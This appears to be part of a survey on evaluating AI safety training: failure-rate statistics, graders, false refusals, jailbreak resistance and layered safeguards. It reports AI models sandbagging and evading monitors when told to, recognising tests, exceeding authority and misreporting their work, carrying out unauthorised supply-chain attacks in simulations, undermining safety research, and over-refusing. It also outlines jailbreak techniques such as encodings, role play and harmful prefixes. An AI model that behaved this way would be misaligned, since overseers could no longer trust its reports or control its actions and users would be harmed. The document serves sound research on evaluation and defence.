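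### Why the test needs new prompts

A model trained on a prompt and its correct response may have learned little beyond that response, so testing it on the same prompt would mostly measure memory. Light rewordings have a similar problem. Developers can instead set aside whole clusters of failures for testing before anyone writes training examples, as Zhang and colleagues' agent did.

A test set also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to make a choice. If the developer trains 30 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. A final set of prompts that nobody has used to choose between candidates gives a fairer result.

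Choosing test prompts because the old model failed on them can make a new model look better even if it isn't. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, at random. Testers run every prompt once and keep the 100 or so on which it failed. If they run those prompts again on the same model, it will fail on only about 10, so the failure rate will seem to have dropped by 90%.

This effect may partly explain Meta's finding that retraining Llama 2 fixed most known failures. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one corrects for it, though the comparison would still favour the new model somewhat because testers chose the prompts for the old one's weaknesses. Results on OpenAI's difficult conversations need the same care, because the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

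A fixed set of prompts, even new ones, is a poor test of how a model handles an attacker who adapts, because it contains only attacks that somebody thought of before seeing the model. MART's target model, for instance, looked much safer on the fixed sets than against its current attacker. OpenAI used both kinds of test for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company retested jailbreaks from earlier periods to check that old fixes still held, then ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers.

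### What a test without failures leaves open

Suppose the new model resists all 1,000 attacks in a test. A model that fails rarely can get through 1,000 trials by luck, so its true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

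If a model produces no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. That result is compatible with up to about 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

If expert testers work for 3,000 hours and find no working attacks, the average time to find one could still be as short as 1,000 hours, assuming they find attacks at a steady rate.

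Small tests leave wide margins of error even when they find failures. In the example of the chatbot that worked out a street name from photographs, 14 of 20 rewordings succeeded against the old model and 3 against the new one. Standard 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are about 48% to 86% for the old model and about 5% to 36% for the new one. The developer can be fairly sure the model improved on this kind of request, but can't tell whether the remaining failure rate is one in 20 or one in three.

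A low failure rate can also add up. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If an attack succeeds 0.05% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is above 99%. Whether 0.05% is low enough therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices, and on how much damage one success would do.

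These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what users will send. A developer learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one attack than from a thousand different attacks. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than 39%.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer can get more information from each prompt by running it many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the share of harmful responses to a single prompt its elicitation probability (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A jailbreak that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01, and a test that ran it once would probably record a failed attack.

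Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. As users send more prompts, the most dangerous one among them is likely to be worse. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If P(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log P(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log P by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is two-thirds:

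| Number of prompts (n) | Source of the figure | −log₁₀ P(n) | Probability P(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Measured | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | Measured | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Forecast | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | Forecast | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

An ordinary test that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find no failures. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

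To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

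The new method, which fitted a curve to only the worst test prompts, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all of them. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating text. A real attacker would accept many different answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

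The researchers also calculated the chance of at least one harmful response when each of n prompts runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' elicitation probabilities. This total can be high even if every individual prompt almost always fails. A developer who patches only the worst prompts may therefore leave much of the risk in place.

Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap attacker model and fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better most often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

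Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and may need a very large number of responses to catch a one-in-a-million failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability of a single rare event precisely, and suggests using the estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, but popular models receive billions a day. The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, so their forecasts are a better guide to accidental failures and unskilled misuse than to attacks by a determined expert.

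### Refusing harmful and harmless requests together

XSTest, the source of several false refusal figures for Llama 3, Phi-3 and o1, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts. The harmless prompts fall into ten categories, including definitions and historical events. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives results for seven small models. The last column shows the share of harmful prompts each model refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused.

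| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Mistral | 4.0% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 51.8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% | 79.1 |
| Gemma | 95.5% | 21.6% | 73.9 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% | 70.1 |

Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Phi-2 and Mistral refused almost nothing, while Gemma and Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts and more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Training can produce this pattern by making a model more likely to refuse any prompt, without making it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The last column roughly measures how well each model distinguishes them. Llama 3 did best on this measure, although two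 other models refused more harmful prompts. The trade-off does not always hold, since Phi-3-mini did worse than Phi-3-medium on both kinds of prompt.

False refusals matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses all of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly refuses 1,000 and wrongly refuses 9,990, or about ten harmless requests for each harmful one. To make that ratio one to one, the developer would have to cut the false refusal rate to about 0.1%.

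XSTest is too small to measure a very low false refusal rate, since each refusal among its 250 harmless prompts adds 0.4 percentage points. Even a model that answered all of them could have a false refusal rate of up to 1.2% on prompts of this kind. Most people's questions don't sound criminal, so a model's rate in ordinary use may be far lower than its XSTest score. Developers need a large sample of everyday requests to measure that rate.

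### How the grader changes the result

Every measure so far relies on someone or something to judge the responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the grader to decide what counted as harm.

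To see how much this matters, the researchers ran eight graders on the same responses. They tested two older Llama models on 520 harmful requests from a popular test set, using two attacks. One attack altered the prompt, and the other altered the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. The graders were a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses from the first attack by hand.

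That attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, according to the human labels. The automated graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed that 918 responses were failed attacks and 10 were successful ones. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the human found. Overall agreement was high only because most responses were easy to judge.

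Two of the classifiers ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 a success rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 1.9%, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 2 3.5% and Llama 3 7.7%. It flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

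A grader can produce a plausible total while getting most cases wrong. The moderation tool counted 58 successes across both models, close to the human's 48, but the two agreed on only 13. A developer who made training examples from the tool's list would mostly be correcting responses that were already acceptable.

Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it as violent, while another classifier and one of the GPT-4o graders treated it as parody. Results also depended on the cutoff for success. On one grader's scale of 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

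The human labels came from one person, and someone else might have labelled some outputs differently. But under every grader, the attack on the model's internals was far more effective than the other attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A large change between rounds will usually appear whichever grader is used, while a change of two or three points may not. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the grader against a small hand-labelled sample, publishing its instructions and cutoff, and trying more than one grader when comparing models.

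Grader errors become more serious as the model gets safer. If a grader correctly flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the failure rate it reports is

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

In Wan and colleagues' test, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of the 48 successes (94%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992 responses (2%). If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a grader with that accuracy would give a measured rate of about 2.11%. If another round of training halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only to 2.06%. The developer could easily conclude that the round had achieved nothing, so when failures are this rare, somebody has to read the flagged responses.

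Fine-tuning can also produce kinds of responses that a grader has not been used on before. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. A model trained on multiple-choice science questions lost the ability to hold a conversation and often answered these prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 marked many of those answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone carry out a harmful request, so the lost ability appeared in the results as a loss of safety.

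The same researchers found that refusal rates and harmfulness scores did not track each other, even for models that wrote normal sentences. This is a particular problem for a developer that trains for safe completions, because a grader that only checks for refusals will count a useful answer with no dangerous detail as a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A test measures behaviour in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. Its measured failure rate is then

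measured rate = r × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not.

A model might fail 2% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, its measured failure rate is 1.14%. If it learns to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, while users still see the 2% rate. Retraining could cause this if the safety examples all have the contrived look of a test.

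Developers can check a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often, and these explanations would have opposite implications for the test results.

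The chain of thought is also becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. This shows that the model can do so when instructed, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But a test for dangerous knowledge requires the model to do its best, and monitoring its reasoning cannot guarantee that it does.

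Tests built from real work should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Developers can also check test results against monitoring data, but only after release.

### Deciding whether to release

A developer also needs a rule for acting on these measurements. It can set limits before testing, such as the highest acceptable upper bound on the failure rate for each severe harm and the highest acceptable false refusal rate. Separate limits are safer than a limit on the average, because a large improvement on hate speech could hide worse results on weapons in an average. If the model misses a limit, the developer can run another round, add protection outside the model or cancel the release.

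In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

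The four measures at the start of this section might all have missed these faults. A model can exceed its authority and give a false account of its work even when the user's request is legitimate and no attacker is involved. The decision contrasts with the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, none of which led a developer to withhold its model.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is practical because the same tests can be run on both, but it makes the older model the standard, including its faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra fairly misaligned already, and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models advance.

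GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI found that the newer model was less resistant to jailbreaks, adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse, and released it. A decline on some measure was therefore not enough to stop a release, and OpenAI also had to judge how serious each decline was and whether it could compensate in time.

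## What the practice has achieved on deployed models

Deployed models now refuse nearly all undisguised requests for harmful content and seldom refuse harmless ones. Expert attackers can still bypass the safeguards of every system the UK government's testers have tried, although on some systems this now takes hours instead of minutes.

### Casual misuse

Undisguised harmful requests are the easiest misuse to stop. Anthropic tests for these with single requests that break its usage policy, and separately measures false refusals on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

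| Claude model | Harmless response rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 97.27% | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The first two harmless response rates come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, gives the figures for Opus 4.5 and the false refusal rate for Opus 4.1. The last two rows come from *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on the card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has changed the test over time, so comparisons within a single card are the most reliable.

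The share of harmful responses fell from 2.73% with Opus 4 to 1.24% with Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 scored close to the test's maximum, and developers could no longer learn much from the few remaining failures about which model was safer.

Mythos Preview then gave harmful responses about three times as often as Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from illegal drugs, a category that Anthropic had just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of those requests, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6. It was therefore unreliable on this subject even though its overall score was almost 98%. Its results varied little across seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

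Later Claude models have not improved steadily either. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests about as well as Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. Mythos 5.1 also made few false refusals, but Anthropic reports that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

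The most worrying regression concerned vulnerable users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in their system card that they responded less well than earlier models to some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that parts of child safety needed work. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins, and said it was also working on the problem in training. Until that succeeds, companies that build their own chatbots on these models have to write suitable instructions themselves.

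OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more consistent progress. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult conversations drawn from real use. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings. The one apparent decline, on hateful requests that included images, was small enough to be due to chance.

Google publishes less. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for a model that is no longer its newest, gives safety results only as changes from the previous version. On its main automated test of text responses, the change was +0.10 percentage points. The card doesn't give the starting score, so readers can't tell what share of failures this gain removed. It would be half if the earlier model scored 99.8%, but only one in a hundred if it scored 90%.

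### Longer conversations and agents

A user's purpose may become clear only over several messages. OpenAI tests this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's purpose, and found significant gains for Astra. In another test, a simulated user responds to the model, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. Astra improved there too, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, by contrast, performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. The two companies use different tests, so these results cannot be used to judge whose model is safer.

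Agents have become much more resistant to prompt injection. When OpenAI attacked Astra with hidden instructions written by its automated attacker GPT-Red, 0.21% of the attacks succeeded. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%, about 18 times higher. But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the test did not measure Astra's resistance to an unfamiliar attacker.

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI reports that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, Astra's figure implies an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is substantial, but an attacker who can plant hidden instructions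 in many places still has a realistic chance of success.

### Determined attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, often before release and in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the first two years. According to the report's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

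Some systems took far longer to jailbreak than others. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons. The later system took about 40 times as much effort. Davies (2025) put the times at about 10 minutes and more than seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work.

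The ratio partly reflects the difference between reusing an old method and having to find a new one, because the 10-minute attack was public and the testers already knew it. Davies, who works at the institute, calls time a rough measure. The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute counted whether a model complied, but did not check whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

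Protection is also very uneven. Davies gives these approximate times for an expert to break a model's safeguards:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, different harms | 10 minutes (other harmful content) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

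These differences explain why a company can truthfully report strong resistance to jailbreaks while users post screenshots of its model writing abuse. The company may have concentrated on blocking help with weapons. The institute found much less progress on models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can alter those models directly.

Attackers are improving as well. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that takes experts hours to break offers less protection if software can do some of the searching. Davies had predicted that attacks would become more sophisticated as defences improved, and thought developers were still "a long way from cracking it" against skilled adversaries.

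Developers' own later tests are more encouraging, though they do not rule out such attacks. After internal and external red teaming of Fable 5's protections against cyberattacks, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns and had played no part in its training. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attacks. Astra did better than earlier models, which suggests that its training carried over to unfamiliar attackers.

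### Investment and capability

Davies found that more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better in a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. This gives little support to the hope people once had that models would become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent, since a capable enough model would recognise what an attacker was doing. In a linear fit, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Capability was measured by scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which Davies acknowledges is a flawed measure.

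Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' targeted investment in safety classifiers and additional training. The low R² does not establish this by itself, because it shows only that capability explains little of the variation. The model that withstood attacks for five hours on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects is better evidence. Its capability was the same in both tests, so the difference must have come from something specific to biology, which developers had made a special effort to safeguard.

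This also means that a model's resistance to jailbreaks on one subject does not predict its resistance on another. A developer that wants its model to be as hard to jailbreak on fraud as on biological weapons probably has to put effort into both.

### Which safeguard did the work

The institute's times are for systems with several protections, so they do not show how much fine-tuning contributed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers: refusals that the model learned in training, classifiers that run alongside it, and later analysis that detects and disrupts abusive users. Anthropic also protects Fable 5 by having an older model, Opus 4.8, answer requests that touch on certain sensitive subjects.

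Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is open only to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the safeguards on Fable 5 took effect in less than 5% of sessions at launch and sometimes caught harmless requests. False refusal figures from tests of the model alone would miss those interruptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic kept the same division for its November models, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

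One way to separate the layers is to test a model with its outside protections switched off, as OpenAI does in its jailbreak tests. In the cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques. The comparison may favour Astra because, according to the system card, attackers wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak test to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check for memorisation, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had not supplied training data, and Astra still refused at a high rate.

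The clearest separation of the safeguards' effects comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses biological risks, received versions of the same model with different safeguards. In one test, it asked for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
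| No biological safeguards in or around the model | 0% |
| First version with classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with all production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even without classifiers, but the new model refused almost none. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed this, because the classifiers blocked every request. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release.

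The first version sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and helped with the rest, rather than complying outright. SecureBio points out that a user could still apply this help to the dangerous material. Uppaal and colleagues found the same weakness in general answers to dual-use questions.

The updated version's perfect score comes from the same test that exposed the fault, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles other dangerous requests. SecureBio also argues that the model still needs its own refusals even with classifiers in place. An attacker may get past a classifier, and a developer may switch one off for trusted customers. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task itself, which shows how much the model could do if both layers failed.

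Instructions are another safeguard, and OpenAI's tests of workplace agents show how they interact with training. OpenAI placed agents in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous task instructions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a written policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval.

| Tasks with a harmful unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
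|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented more than half of the harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data. Astra had fewer harmful outcomes without the policy than the older model had with it, so training now prevented most of the harm that the instructions used to prevent. The policy still cut Astra's rate of unauthorised purchases from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it did not reduce data leaks.

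None of these comparisons isolates the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which is difficult to do when a model's training combines several methods. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI first fine-tuned the model on examples that reason about its refusal policy, as in deliberative alignment. xAI then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests, added techniques similar to safe completions on some subjects, and had the model generate attacks. The finished model's refusal rate reflects all of these steps. Astra's training was at least as mixed, with safety changes at every stage from the choice of pre-training data onwards.

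To measure what fine-tuning adds, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the safety examples and one without. Bianchi and colleagues did this with small open models and found a large effect on plain harmful requests. For the largest deployed models, the evidence supports only the conclusion that safety training as a whole, which includes fine-tuning, makes a large difference to the model's own behaviour.

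### How far outsiders can check the figures

Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, examined how well outsiders can verify them. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents but did not test the models, which were offline at the time under a US export control order.

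They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or unpublished methods, and others on very large amounts of compute or settings that customers cannot use. The harmless response rates have a similar limitation. An outsider can't run OpenAI's or xAI's test on a competitor's model, because OpenAI builds its difficult conversations from users' chats and xAI's refusal test is an internal dataset.

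Simula also criticises how the card presents bad news. Mythos 5 was worse than earlier models at handling self-harm and resisting prompt injection. In tests by the UK institute, it was also about seven times as likely to undermine safety research tasks. The card disclosed all of this, but Simula's researchers argue that it gave these results too little prominence under a reassuring headline. The card's summary partly supports this criticism, because it begins by stating that the models generally perform similarly to previous ones and mentions the decline on suicide and self-harm two sentences later. This poor emphasis is less serious than leaving the results out.

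Simula also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An independent tester who did not know about it could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar limits on verification at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into its training data. Critics can find more problems when a company publishes more, so counting the regressions in each company's documentation would be a poor way to rank developers.

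Independent tests can also contradict a card's overall message. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and cited several tests in which Astra made no attempt to break the rules. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since the tests covered different situations. OpenAI had warned that a model with no failures in its tests might still break rules elsewhere.

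## Why fixes often fail to carry over to new situations

After safety training, a model may refuse a request in one form but answer the same request in another. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces this to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the first two aims. Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety examples cover only a small part of the range of text used in pre-training, so the model can use some of the abilities it gained there without the caution it learned from those examples.

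### Conflicting aims and missing coverage

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, leading models in early 2023. They started with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. When the researchers asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The most effective attacks, which combined several simple ones, succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model.

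The researchers labelled the responses by hand and counted any relevant answer as a success, accurate or not. The figures therefore measure how often the models stopped refusing more than how useful the answers would have been to a criminal. Both models are long obsolete, but the pattern of failures still helps explain newer results.

Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play format, while other kinds of attack still worked. This suggests that Claude had learned to refuse the format but not to recognise the same harmful purpose in other kinds of attack.

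*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests that this kind of narrow learning happens because words such as "exploit" are common in harmful training examples, so a model can learn to refuse when it sees them without learning what makes a request harmful. Fine-tuning increases the probability of a refusal's first token less strongly as that token becomes more likely. If sensitive words alone make a refusal nearly certain, further training does little to teach the model anything subtler. The paper supports this explanation with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, so it is plausible rather than demonstrated. It would explain why the same model refuses innocent questions about security but fails to refuse harmful requests in mild language.

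*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) looked for a similar shortcut inside two models by switching off the neurons that mattered most for reasoning. The models got worse at a reasoning task but hardly any worse at a safety task, and the paper concludes that refusals do not depend on reasoning. But performance on the safety task may have held up because that task was much easier. Before switching off the neurons, the researchers could read the right answer to the safety task from the models' internal activity with nearly 100% accuracy at every layer. For the reasoning task, accuracy reached just over 60%, and only in later layers.

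Greater ability can make the coverage problem worse. When Wei and colleagues sent encoded requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered about a third of the harmful requests. Its safety training did not cover this new ability. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter would fail to understand the request.

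Wei and colleagues also doubt that a larger model would resolve the conflict between aims. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for example, any gain in safety has to outweigh the penalty for the drift it causes, whatever the model's size. They suggest that developers may have to introduce human values during pre-training. They could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their evidence for both causes is indirect.

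### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mainly changed how two models began their responses. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each. At every position k in the answer, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how much two sets of probabilities differ:

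Dₖ = Σ_y p_chat(y) log [p_chat(y) / p_base(y)].

Here y runs over the possible next tokens, given the request and the answer so far. Suppose the chat model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.02. If all other tokens count as one group, the divergence is

0.9 log(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2.

The divergence is 0 if both models give the same probabilities. For Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

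The chat models also relied on stock openings. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase. When the researchers made the base version of Llama 2 begin its responses with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a response that opens as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the opening.

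An ordinary test can miss this weakness. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening).

Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of continuing from that opening at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. But if something gets the model past the opening, it will still continue 80% of the time. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than half when the response began with harmful text.

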